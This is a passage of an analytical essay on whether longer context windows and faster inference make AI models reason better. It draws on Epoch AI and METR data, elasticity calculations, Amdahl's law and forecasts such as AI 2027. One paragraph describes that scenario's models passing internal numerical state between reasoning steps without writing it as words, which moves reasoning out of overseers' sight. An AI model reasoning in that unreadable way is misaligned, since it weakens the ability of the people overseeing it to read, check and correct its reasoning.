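General ability kept improving over the same period. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI found that the leading score rose by about 14 points a year after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for leading models without reasoning training. The table compares three OpenAI models' index scores with their context windows. The 400,000-token figure comes from eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.2 ‘Garlic’ with 400K Context Window for Enterprise Coding*.

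| Model | Released | Window (tokens) | Capabilities index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 1,000,000 | 137.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 400,000 | 153.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 1,050,000 | 158.7 |

The index rose by nearly 16 points while the context window shrank by 60%, then rose by another 5 points when the window grew again.

Like IQ, the index has no natural zero, so these scores can't give an elasticity. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores exactly 130 and GPT-5 exactly 150, both without a margin of error, so Epoch appears to have set the scale by fixing those two scores. From GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5, which scored 162.5 in June 2026, the index rose by 8%. If Epoch had subtracted 100 from every score, the same improvement would be 25%. Differences between scores are still meaningful.

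The timing nevertheless fits poorly with the proportional claim. Leading models without reasoning training gained about 6 points a year while the longest windows were growing 30-fold a year. After windows levelled off, progress was more than twice as fast. Longer windows could still have helped earlier, because a reasoning model's working has to fit in its window. Qwen3.5-27B wrote an average of nearly 29,000 tokens per olympiad problem, about seven times the 4,096-token window that ChatGPT had at launch. But a window of a few hundred thousand tokens would have been enough, and leading models had that by 2024.

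Earlier studies of the general factor in AI models didn't include context length, but Epoch's two data sets allow a rough comparison. For the 35 models with both a usable length and a score on the index, the score correlates at 0.73 with the logarithm of the usable length. Its correlation with the logarithm of the context window is −0.13, which is too weak to distinguish from zero.

Even if a forecaster treats usable length as the machine equivalent of working memory, it can't serve as an independent cause of general ability. Usable length is a measure of how accurately a model answers questions, so it is partly a result of that ability. Some of the same test scores may also be used to calculate both usable length and general ability. Forecasting reasoning from usable length would require forecasting usable length first, and window size is little help in predicting it.

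### What a larger window makes possible

Extra context helps most when it contains relevant information the model couldn't otherwise get. At Epoch's estimate of 10 tokens per line of code, a million-token window holds about 100,000 lines. A coding assistant with a whole program in its window may detect that changing one file will break another, which it might miss if the second file didn't fit.

Retrieval software can do some of this by picking out the documents that seem most relevant. But Understanding AI points out that it often picks the wrong ones when a question is complicated, and that it doesn't let a model reason across a large collection. For example, a lawyer might want a summary of hundreds of thousands of emails, and a small selection wouldn't be enough.

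Agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by using tools, also need room in the context window because they accumulate instructions, error messages, search results and records of what they have already tried. Losing the record of past attempts could make an agent repeat a failed one. But much of the accumulated text becomes irrelevant as the work goes on, and Rodionov and colleagues' results suggest that leftover text can make a model check its work less carefully. Whether keeping more text helps depends on how much of it the agent still needs.

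These gains are real, and a forecaster should expect more of them if windows grow again. The size of those further gains will depend on how many valuable tasks are too long for current windows, and correlations between memory and intelligence in people can't show how many there are.

### Could a long context replace learning on the job?

Epoch AI makes a more ambitious case in an essay on very long contexts. Today's models form no lasting memories of their own, but Epoch suggests that a model with a large enough context window could keep a record of its work there and learn from its earlier successes and mistakes.

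If an agent records its screen twice a second and each image takes 250 tokens, it uses 500 tokens a second. A million-token window would hold about 33 minutes of recording, and a 10-million-token window would hold between five and six hours. A window of 10 billion tokens would hold nearly eight months of continuous recording, or almost 700 eight-hour working days. Text needs far fewer tokens. Epoch estimates that a person reads and thinks the equivalent of about 100,000 tokens in a working day, so a window of around 40 million tokens might hold a year's experience.

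This would give a finished model something like a child's learning period, when better memory can lead to better reasoning. It is the most plausible way for a larger window to produce broad improvements, but nobody has shown that a model can learn a job this way over months. Epoch acknowledges that written records may leave out much of what experienced workers know. It also acknowledges that models running a simulated vending-machine business sometimes go badly wrong long before their windows are full.

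A cheaper approach is to have the model condense its experience into short lessons, but this can go wrong too. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* attributes a collapse in puzzle-solving to faulty lessons that models wrote for themselves, and reports that padding the prompt to 791,000 tokens had a much smaller effect. This is a reason to keep the full record if developers can afford it.

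Cost is a serious obstacle. OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens for GPT-6 Astra, and doubles the price for the whole request when the input exceeds 272,000 tokens. At the higher price, reading 40 million tokens would cost $800. Reusing them from a cache would cost $80 per request, and an agent may make hundreds of requests in a day. Reading 10 billion tokens would cost $200,000, and each reuse would cost $20,000. Storing those 10 billion tokens would take about 3 million gigabytes of chip memory at the rate AI21 estimated for Llama 3.1 70B. Google DeepMind built a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro with a 10-million-token window but didn't release it because of the cost.

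Long contexts could also improve reasoning through training. Developers could train models on tasks that take days or weeks, with the whole attempt fitting in context, and the models might then reason better even on short problems. Epoch expects this to be important but warns that it would slow down research, because developers would have to wait for these long attempts to finish before they could tell whether a new training method works.

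## Does faster inference make models reason better?

A model that runs on faster hardware gives the same answers sooner. Speed can improve the answers only if someone uses the saved time for a longer chain of thought, more attempts at the problem, or more rounds of feedback, such as running a program, reading the error message and fixing the code.

Feedback also takes time that faster inference doesn't reduce. Suppose a coding agent spends two minutes writing a change and then waits three minutes for the tests to run. It completes 12 rounds an hour. Doubling its inference speed raises that to 15, and even instant inference would raise it only to 20.

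### What sets the speed

A language model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chips have to read the model's weights from memory. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, worked out how long this takes. Llama 3 70B has 70 billion parameters, which fill 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, and Nvidia's H100 chip can read 3.3 terabytes a second. Several chips can read different parts of the model at the same time, but they then have to exchange results about four times in each of the model's 80 layers. The exchanges take longer as more chips take part. In a simple version of Erdil's model,

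time per token = W ÷ (N × B) + 4L × 2t × (√N − 1)

Here W is the size of the weights, N is the number of chips, B is how fast each chip reads its memory, L is the number of layers, and t is the time a signal takes to pass between two chips, about a millionth of a second.

| Chips | Reading weights | Communicating | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10.6 ms | 0.6 ms | 89 |
| 26 | 1.6 ms | 2.6 ms | 234 |
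| 104 | 0.4 ms | 5.9 ms | 159 |

Beyond 26 chips, adding more makes the model slower, so this hardware has a top speed regardless of budget. Real systems are slower than the formula implies. The fastest provider using Nvidia chips served this model at about 150 tokens per second in 2024.

Speed also falls roughly with the square root of the number of parameters, so a model four times the size runs about half as fast. Epoch AI finds that speed rises only with the cube root of memory bandwidth. Groq's specialised chips each have about 24 times the bandwidth of an Nvidia H100, but Erdil found that Groq was generally only two to three times as fast as the best provider using Nvidia chips.

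A long context slows the model further, because the chips also have to read the stored keys and values of the earlier tokens. To generate each token, Mistral Large 2 has to read 244 gigabytes of weights, which all users share, and a context of 100,000 tokens adds 36 gigabytes for each user.

Operators can also trade speed for lower cost. Once the chips have read the weights, they can use them for many users at once, which makes each token cheaper but can make each user wait longer. SemiAnalysis, a firm that benchmarks AI hardware, measured this trade-off on AMD's MI355X chip with GLM 5.3, a 744-billion-parameter model.

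| Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second per chip | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 82 | 17,397 | $0.02 |
| 145 | 8,075 | $0.05 |
| 208 | 4,423 | $0.09 |

Making the model 2.5 times as fast for each user cut the chip's total output by three quarters and made each token about four times as expensive.

Speculative decoding speeds up inference at little extra cost. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. If the small model drafts five tokens at a time and the large one accepts each with a probability of 0.8, a pass yields about 3.4 tokens on average. Erdil estimated that this would raise the speed of Llama 3.1 405B from 35 to 71 tokens per second, with each token costing about 12% more. The rule for accepting drafts keeps every possible answer exactly as likely as if the large model had written alone, so the added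 speed cannot make the model reason any better or worse.

### Speed, capacity and price

Reports of rapid progress in inference often describe total capacity, which can grow without any user getting faster answers. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the world's stock of Nvidia's Blackwell chips could produce between 500 million and 20 billion output tokens per second with Kimi K2.6, a large open model, depending on context length. This capacity is growing 3.4-fold a year. The estimate assumes that each user gets at least 35 tokens per second. Operators could use the added capacity to serve more users or run more attempts in parallel, but each chain of thought could still take as long as before.

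A newer estimate shows even faster growth. In November 2026, Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The measure, which Li introduced in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026), accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic.

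The top speed for a single user seems to have risen much more slowly. Erdil estimated that, without speculative decoding, Llama 3 70B could reach at most 105 tokens per second on Nvidia's V100 (2017) and 152 on the H100 (2022), a gain of 45% in five years. Nvidia's newer racks closely connect 72 chips, compared with eight in Erdil's calculation, which should shorten the delays. But Epoch AI fitted its own model to 111 recent test runs and still found a fixed delay of about 5 milliseconds per step, however few users there were. That delay alone would limit a model to 200 steps per second, though speculative decoding can produce several tokens per step.

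Stewart (2026) writes in *The Epoch Brief* that the price of a given level of performance is falling faster for AI than for any other transformative technology in history. Lower prices don't necessarily mean faster inference, since operators can cut the price per token by serving more users at once. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also points out that reasoning models can cost less per token but more overall, because they write so many more tokens.

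### How much does longer thinking help?

Epoch AI has data up to May 2025 on how long models took to answer benchmark questions. On hard competition maths problems, OpenAI's GPT-4o got 53% right in about 16 seconds each, while o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, got 89% right in about 15 seconds. o1-mini was trained to use a long chain of thought, and it evidently wrote one quickly enough that users waited no longer than they did for GPT-4o.

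*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives a common rule of thumb for how accuracy depends on the length of that thinking. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes the rule to work by Snell and colleagues in 2024:

accuracy ≈ a × log(tokens) + b

With logarithms to base 10, a is the gain from using ten times as many tokens. Suppose a is 12 percentage points and a model gets 60% right with 1,000 tokens. It will get 72% with 10,000 tokens and 84% with 100,000. If a user can wait only a minute for an answer, making the model ten times as fast adds 12 points, and doubling its speed adds 3.6. The rule has to fail eventually, because accuracy can't exceed 100%, and according to the guide, returns drop sharply beyond some number of tokens that varies by task.

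Epoch AI's data include results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model, with four limits on its thinking. The science questions come from GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level test with four options per question.

| Thinking limit (tokens) | Science: time | Science: accuracy | Maths: time | Maths: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No thinking | 13 s | 66% | 16 s | 68% |
| 16,000 | 113 s | 77% | 110 s | 86% |
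| 32,000 | 153 s | 77% | 140 s | 90% |
| 64,000 | 164 s | 77% | 153 s | 91% |

On the science questions, taking 8.6 times as long raised accuracy from 66% to 77%, an elasticity of only 0.07. On the maths problems the elasticity was 0.12. If the model had run 8.6 times as fast, someone willing to wait only 13 seconds could have had 77% accuracy on the science questions instead of 66%. But the science score stopped rising at 77%, so beyond that point a faster chip would only have delivered the same accuracy sooner. Doubling the limit from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens barely changed the time taken, which suggests that the model rarely used the extra allowance.

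Epoch AI also compared different models and found that those with half the error rate are typically two to six times slower. This looks like a bigger improvement for the extra time than Claude's on science, but the slower models may also be larger or better trained, so giving one model two to six times as long won't necessarily halve its errors.

### More attempts

A model can also use extra computation to try the same problem many times, which *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) calls the most common form of test-time scaling. If each attempt independently has a probability p of being right, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right is

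1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is 40% in 10 attempts and 99.4% in 100. If its chance on each attempt is zero, it won't solve the problem however many attempts it makes.

A right answer among 100 attempts is useful only if someone can recognise it. Automatic tests can do this for some programs, and proof checkers can for formal mathematics. Other checks are less reliable. Suppose a checker passes every right answer but also 1% of the wrong ones. If each attempt has a 5% chance of being right, 84% of the answers that pass are right. On the hardest problems, where that chance might be 0.1%, only 9% are.

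When no checker is available, a common approach is to choose the answer that appears most often. This works well if the right answer is more common than any single wrong one. But if a model gives the right answer 5% of the time and the same wrong answer 30% of the time, a vote among 100 attempts will almost always pick the wrong one.

A model can make separate attempts at a problem at the same time, so *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) distinguishes total tokens from sequential tokens, which the model must write one after another. A hundred attempts of 10,000 tokens each add up to a million tokens, but only 10,000 are sequential. At 100 tokens per second for each attempt, the hundred attempts take 100 seconds if run all at once and nearly three hours if run in turn. Repeated attempts therefore depend mainly on total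 capacity, which is growing quickly, and much less on the speed each user sees.

### Problems that need steps in order

A chain of thought can't be split up in the same way, because each step may depend on the one before. Nearly all language models are transformers, which pass each token through a fixed number of layers. Llama 3 70B uses 80 layers per token, whether it is adding two small numbers or working on an olympiad problem. It can do many computations in parallel within each layer, but only 80 layers of computation in sequence before it has to produce a token. Writing down an intermediate result and reading it back lets the model continue from that result with another 80 layers of computation.

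In 2023, William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved a limit on what a transformer can compute in one pass. They showed that if its numerical precision grows only slowly with the length of the input, a circuit with a fixed number of layers can compute anything the transformer can. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no such circuit can track swaps among five objects when the list of swaps can be any length. This task is a general version of the swapping puzzles that only the largest models in Kearns's analysis tended to solve.

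Written steps remove this limit. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a transformer can track the swaps if it can write steps in proportion to the length of the list. If the number of steps can grow polynomially, meaning as any fixed power of the input length, a transformer can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Zhiyuan Li and colleagues proved in 2024 that a chain of T steps is enough for any calculation a circuit with T logic gates can do. They also trained small transformers on such problems and found that a chain of thought greatly improved the accuracy of those with few layers.

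These theorems describe what a transformer could do with the right weights. They don't guarantee that training will find those weights, or that a real model will get every step right. Some problems also need fewer sequential steps than they seem to. A solver can combine 1,024 swaps in ten rounds by merging neighbouring swaps in pairs, then merging the results in pairs, and so on. A model with more layers can therefore handle longer lists in one pass.

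Other problems have no known shortcut of this kind. One example is squaring a number, keeping the remainder after dividing by some enormous number, and repeating this a million times. Unless the solver knows the factors of the divisor, the fastest known method is to do the squarings in order. Cryptographers use this to make puzzles that take a chosen length of time to solve. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Yuxi Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that many important problems in mathematics, physical simulation and planning are sequential in this sense. If so, progress on them will require longer chains of computation as well as more parallel computation.

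The strongest argument that inference speed matters for reasoning is that some problems require a long sequence of steps within a limited time. At 100 tokens per second, a model can write 360,000 tokens in an hour. If a problem needs a million tokens in sequence, running separate attempts on more chips won't solve it within the hour, but a model three times as fast could. As with context windows, the benefit comes in a jump, when the model becomes fast enough to finish the problem in the time available.

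The argument is weaker for mechanical steps, because a model can write a short program to do them. An ordinary processor can do a million squarings in seconds. Token speed is the limit only for long chains of steps that each take some judgement, and it is unclear how many valuable problems are like that.

### When longer thinking hurts

Extra thinking can waste time or even lower accuracy. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested two open models from early 2025, DeepSeek-R1-32B and s1-32B, on 60 problems from the AIME, an American high-school maths competition. With a limit of 500 thinking tokens, they got 28.2% and 24.8% right, respectively. The gain from each extra 500 tokens shrank as the limit rose, and accuracy peaked at 12,000 tokens before falling. Each problem is worth 1.7 percentage points, so some of the fall could be chance.

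*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes budget forcing, a method for controlling how long a model thinks. Researchers insert the marker that normally ends the model's thinking to stop it early, or replace that marker with the word "Wait" to keep it going. The s1 model did better on reasoning tasks when this method made it think longer. That is compatible with the peak at 12,000 tokens, since a model can improve a lot before more thinking starts to hurt its performance.

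Agarwal and colleagues compared short and long chains of thought in eight open models, using AIME problems and GPQA Diamond. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five of the models.

| Model | Easy, short | Easy, long | Hard, short | Hard, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95 | 72 | 61 | 48 |
| QwQ-32B | 91 | 70 | 58 | 58 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92 | 85 | 48 | 53 |
| Qwen3-32B | 75 | 63 | 22 | 45 |
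| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 90 | 52 | 51 | 20 |

All eight models were less accurate on easy problems when they wrote more. On hard problems, Qwen3-32B was much more accurate when it wrote more, and GPT-OSS-120B was slightly more accurate. Qwen3-235B-Instruct, which had no special training in reasoning, did much worse when it wrote more.

Long chains don't necessarily cause the mistakes. The comparison covers only problems on which a model wrote both short and long answers, so harder problems don't explain why the long answers look worse. But a model that makes a mistake may keep writing because it is stuck, and stopping it sooner wouldn't make it right. Experiments that change the thinking limit are better evidence of harm, as are tests designed to provoke it, such as the counting tasks with distracting details that Gema and colleagues used in 2025. Agarwal and colleagues cite the Gema study's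 finding that longer reasoning can reinforce mistakes.

Training may prevent some of the harm. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that models trained with GRPO, a popular algorithm, can't sustain long chains, while models trained with other algorithms can. This fits the difference between DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, but those models differ in other ways too, and the grouping sometimes rests on small differences. They class the 32-billion-parameter version of R1 as a model that benefits from long chains on hard problems, but its accuracy on those problems was 34% with long chains and 33% with short ones.

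Operators can also stop a model before further reasoning lowers its accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues found that the accuracy of the best available method kept rising with the computing budget. This is almost true by definition, because operators with a larger budget can always use the method that worked best with a smaller one. Still, it means they can stop a model at 12,000 tokens if its accuracy peaks there, and use the remaining time for something else. Hassid and colleagues, for example, run several chains at once, wait for the shortest few to finish and take a vote among their answers.

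Extra computation helps only if it goes to something useful. Agarwal and colleagues also tried beam search, which extends several of the most probable partial answers at once. The most probable wording isn't always correct, and DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B became much less accurate when the search kept more than two partial answers. None of the reasoning models benefited from a wider search.

### More time or better evidence?

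Giving a language model more steps or attempts is like moving the thresholds further apart in the diffusion model of quick human decisions, and training it better is like raising the drift rate. The analogy is closest for voting, where each attempt adds one piece of evidence to a running total.

Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions. On 70% of the questions, each attempt has a 60% chance of being right, and on the other 30%, each attempt has only a 40% chance. With one attempt per question, the model scores 54%. Taking the majority answer from 101 attempts raises the score to 69%, because the majority is right on 98% of the first group and only 2% of the second. Even a million attempts wouldn't raise the score above 70%. On the second group, the model is like a person with a negative drift rate, who is wrong more often when more careful. A similar mixture of questions could explain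 why Claude 3.7 Sonnet's science score stopped at 77%.

Training can move questions from the second group to the first. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-4 took nearly 9 seconds per science question in June 2023 and got 31% right, little better than the 25% expected from guessing. In February 2025, Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro took less than 8 seconds and got 66% right. Longer waits can't explain that improvement, but faster inference could explain some of it. The data include response times but not token counts, so the newer model may have written more in less time.

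The comparison with people doesn't hold for long chains of thought, because they can produce evidence that wasn't available at the start, such as the result of a calculation too long for one pass. On problems like that, extra time can let a model usually get the right answer where it otherwise couldn't, if its training has made each step reliable enough.

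## How should forecasts treat memory and speed?

Forecasters of advanced AI usually start from what hardware can do and then assume what a mind would gain from it. They seldom cite correlations between memory and intelligence in people. The hardware figures tend to be solid, but the assumed gain is harder to check and often determines the forecast's conclusion.

### Faster minds and better minds

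In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes a speed superintelligence, which could do everything a human mind can do but much faster, from a quality superintelligence, which could do intellectual work that people in practice cannot do. A simulated human brain running 10,000 times as fast as a real one could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon, but the thesis would be no better than the one the original person would have written over several years.

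Bostrom's case for speed is an engineering argument that relies on digital components being ten million times faster than neurons, according to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the chapter. The guide also raises a difficulty with expecting proportional gains. A person who thought ten times as fast would find a fact online about ten times sooner, but it isn't obvious what it would mean to multiply the quality of their thinking by ten.

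Bostrom notes that human working memory holds only four or five chunks, and suggests that a digital mind with more room might grasp complex relationships that people have to work through laboriously. He also warns against comparing human working memory directly with a computer's. His suggestion draws on psychology, but not on correlations between people, and it is a guess about what extra room would allow. Language models already have more room in their context windows, but older models still failed at short problems that used little of it.

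Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, took a more economic approach in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), asking what returns come from bigger, faster or more numerous brains. The evidence comes mostly from human evolution, chess and the history of technology. More brains are a poor substitute for faster ones when each step of a problem builds on the one before. Yudkowsky's example is a 1999 chess match in which Garry Kasparov beat more than 50,000 people who voted on their moves. Similarly, three people who can each hold four items in working memory can't easily share an idea that requires holding 12 at once. These are good reasons to think that a crowd can't replace a better mind, but they don't show how much reasoning improves with memory or speed.

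### Thinking speed in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known forecast with numbers for thinking speed. In the scenario, a leading company in March 2027 runs 200,000 copies of a model called Agent-3, which do the work of 50,000 top programmers at 30 times human speed. The company's research on better algorithms goes only four times as fast, because of other bottlenecks. By September, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 think about 50 times as fast as people, getting through roughly a year of thought every week, and the research goes 50 times as fast.

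Current hardware can already produce text at about 50 times human speed. Epoch AI's rough figure of 100,000 tokens for a person's eight-hour working day comes to 3.5 tokens per second, so 50 times that would be about 170. SemiAnalysis measured up to 208 tokens per second for a model with 744 billion parameters. But an agent may need many more tokens than a person to do the same work, so comparing finished work is a better guide than tokens per second. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, reports that agents typically work at several times the speed of people on tasks the agents complete successfully.

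The scenario's assumption about memory concerns how much information a model can pass from one step of its reasoning to the next, and has little to do with the size of the context window. When a model writes out its reasoning, it picks each token from a vocabulary of around 100,000, so a token can carry at most about 17 bits of information. The model's internal state consists of thousands of numbers, and in the scenario the company finds a way for Agent-3 to pass those numbers to the next step without turning them into words. This too is an engineering argument, because it depends on whether developers can train such a model efficiently, and human memory scores don't help answer that.

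### Doubts about long contexts and long reasoning

Some sceptics doubt that a long written record can replace learning. In a June 2025 essay, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compared relying on one to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving written notes to the next. Nobody would learn to play from even very detailed notes. Patel expected models' summaries of their own past work to be similarly unreliable outside software engineering. His comparison is only an illustration from human learning, but developers could test the claim directly by checking whether an agent with a record of several weeks' work does the job better than one without it. Patel now expects much faster progress than he did then, largely because of AI's results in mathematics.

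Doubts about long chains of thought mostly concern how developers train models to produce them. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, works well in maths and programming because software can check the answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that it is harder to apply to work such as choosing a new research direction, where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Epoch AI warns that the faster progress since reasoning models appeared may not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to check. If so, more time to reason would help models least on those tasks, because their training for them has been less useful.

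### A measure that can double

A forecaster needs a measure of reasoning with a true zero to say whether reasoning grows in proportion to anything. The Epoch Capabilities Index has no true zero, but METR's 50% time horizon does. It is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model is expected to complete half the time.

METR pays skilled professionals to do software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It runs each AI agent on the same tasks, usually six times, and fits a curve for how the chance of success falls as the human time rises. The agent's horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on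 the rest.

A four-hour horizon is twice as long as a two-hour horizon in any unit of time. That ratio is meaningful in a way that an 8% increase in index points is not, though it doesn't mean the model is twice as intelligent.

The horizon also measures something different from both context length and speed. A model that finishes a two-hour task in ten minutes gets the same credit as one that takes an hour, so faster inference doesn't raise the horizon unless the agent was running out of time. Filling a large context window doesn't raise it either. METR doesn't count searching 10 million words for hidden facts as a long task, because many people or many copies of a model could split up the search. Its typical long task does require memory, because it is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they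 have already tried.

The exact horizons are uncertain, especially for recent models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's tests had too few long tasks to give a more precise estimate, and METR called any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) provided an update in November, which Newsroom America says added much longer and more open-ended tasks.

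Growth in the time horizon is easier to measure than its level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. Errors in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, but the doubling time never changed by 10% or more. If every horizon is too long by the same factor, the ratio of one year's horizon to the next stays the same.

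### Working out an elasticity

If two quantities both grow at steady rates, the elasticity of one with respect to the other is

elasticity = ln(yearly growth in horizon) ÷ ln(yearly growth in context length)

Newsroom America reports that the horizon doubles every four months, which is eightfold growth a year. Epoch AI estimated that the longest context windows grew 30-fold a year from mid-2023 to mid-2025. The elasticity is therefore ln 8 ÷ ln 30, or 0.61. If the relationship were causal, doubling the context window would make the horizon about 53% longer.

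Other estimates of horizon growth give similar elasticities. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, estimates growth of about tenfold a year, which gives an elasticity of 0.68. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) report in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Lifland estimated a doubling time of 4.5 months, which gives 0.54.

Changing the measure of context makes far more difference. The table keeps horizon growth at eightfold a year.

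| Measure of context length | Growth in a year | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Longest windows, mid-2023 to mid-2025 | 30-fold | 0.61 |
| Usable length for top models, at the rate of the nine months to mid-2025 | about 1,600-fold | 0.28 |
| OpenAI's window, from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.5 | 1.002-fold | about 900 |
| Largest window, from Llama 4 Scout to Grok 4.20 | 0.2-fold | −1.3 |

OpenAI lists GPT-4.1's window as 1,047,576 tokens, so GPT-5.5's 1,050,000 was only about 0.2% larger a year later. The formula attributes a whole year of progress to that 0.2%. An elasticity of 900 would mean that doubling the window multiplies the horizon by a number with about 270 digits. If the formula instead uses the largest window from any developer, which shrank, it implies that longer windows make models worse.

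The formula would give an elasticity for any two growing quantities, even if neither affects the other. If the horizon grows as e^(gt) and context length as e^(ht), where t is time in years, then the horizon is proportional to context length raised to the power g ÷ h. The balance of a savings account paying 5% interest grows 1.05-fold a year, so the formula would give the time horizon an elasticity of 43 with respect to that balance.

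To find the causal elasticity, a researcher would have to run the same agent on the same tasks with windows of different sizes. The result would probably be close to zero for tasks that fit comfortably in the smaller window and large for those that don't. At Epoch AI's figure of 100,000 tokens a day, and assuming eight-hour days, a 12-hour task would take about 150,000 tokens. A window of 1,050,000 tokens would hold about 84 hours of work, so tasks longer than that might not fit. A horizon of 12 hours in February 2026 that doubled every four months would reach 84 hours in about 11 months, or early 2027.

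Context window size could therefore limit long tasks quite soon if agents need to keep everything they have read and thought. They may run out of room earlier if they use more tokens than people, or later if they can discard most of them. The forecast depends on the length of the task and how many tokens the agent uses and must keep, not on any correlation between memory and intelligence.

### What speed buys

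Faster thinking is valuable even if the thoughts are no better. A company would pay a lot for an engineer who did a year's ordinary work in a week. But most projects include some waiting, and the waiting limits the gain. If a share p of the time goes to work that becomes k times as fast, and the rest takes as long as before, the whole project speeds up by

1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ k)

Under Amdahl's law, the part of a project that doesn't speed up limits how much faster the whole project can get. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, with 80 days of thinking and programming and 20 days of waiting. If AI makes the thinking and programming 50 times as fast, they take 1.6 days and the whole project takes 21.6. That is about 4.6 times as fast as before, and even instant thinking and programming would make the project only five times as fast.

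| Share that speeds up | 2 times as fast | 10 times as fast | 50 times as fast | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 1.7 | 3.6 | 4.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 1.9 | 6.9 | 14.5 | 20 |

Making AI 50 times as fast instead of 10 adds much less than raising the share of the work it speeds up from 80% to 95%. Forecasters should therefore spend more effort finding out what the remaining work consists of than predicting tokens per second.

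In *AI 2027*, Agent-3 programs at 30 times human speed and research goes four times as fast, which fits the formula if the 30-fold speedup applies to about 78% of research time. Agent-4 thinks 50 times as fast as people, and research also goes 50 times as fast. Speed alone could produce that only if research involved no waiting, so the research speedup must also come from having many copies of Agent-4 and from their choosing better experiments.

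### Which parts of research have to wait?

Faster inference lets an AI agent read papers, write code and analyse results more quickly, but it doesn't shorten a training run on a fixed number of chips or an experiment that requires people to try a product for a month. Some experiments also have to happen in order, because researchers need the result of one to design the next.

A laboratory that speeds up all its agents might have fewer chips left for experiments, because running a model faster can take more chips per token. In SemiAnalysis's test, running a model 2.5 times as fast for each user took about four times as many chips per token.

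Faster programming also moves the bottleneck to whatever comes next. In a discussion of Thomas Kwa's analysis of coding at Anthropic, one reader considered a company where half the work isn't coding and can't be replaced. However fast the coding gets, the company can't produce more than twice as much code, because the other half of the work doesn't speed up. It may test product ideas more cheaply without having good ones more often.

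But the formula may be too pessimistic, because it assumes that researchers can't rearrange their work. With more time to think, they could run smaller experiments, choose them more carefully or learn more from each result. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a different formula that allows for this, in which

speed of research = labour^½ × computing power for experiments^½

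Cotra used a rule in which four times as much labour doubles the speed of research, with no upper limit. She applied it to estimate how much AI must be helping researchers if AI models are improving twice as fast as before. Progress in AI comes from both better methods and more computing power for training. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If the total doubles to four units and computing power still contributes one, better methods must contribute three. Research on methods must then go three times as fast, which requires researchers' labour to become nine times as productive.

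Cotra's range is four to nine times, rising to perhaps ten because new improvements get harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12. Cotra describes a tenfold gain as a "time warp" in which researchers experience ten days for every day outside. This illustrates how much more they get done and doesn't mean that inference has become ten times as fast, since the gain could equally come from agents that make fewer mistakes or work on many things at once.

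Both formulas can fit the same current speedup but give very different forecasts. Suppose labour has become ten times as productive and research goes 2.5 times as fast. The first formula fits if two thirds of research time has sped up. The second fits with a labour exponent of 0.4, slightly below Cotra's.

| Gain in labour | Speed of research if a third of the work has to wait | Speed of research if labour can partly replace experiments |
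|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 100 times | 2.9 | 6.3 |
| 1,000 times | 3.0 | 15.8 |

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, draws a similar conclusion from Anthropic's recent progress. A doubling of speed that came mainly from extra labour rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks, but a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress later. Davidson considers this the most plausible kind of bottleneck.

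### Evidence from late 2026

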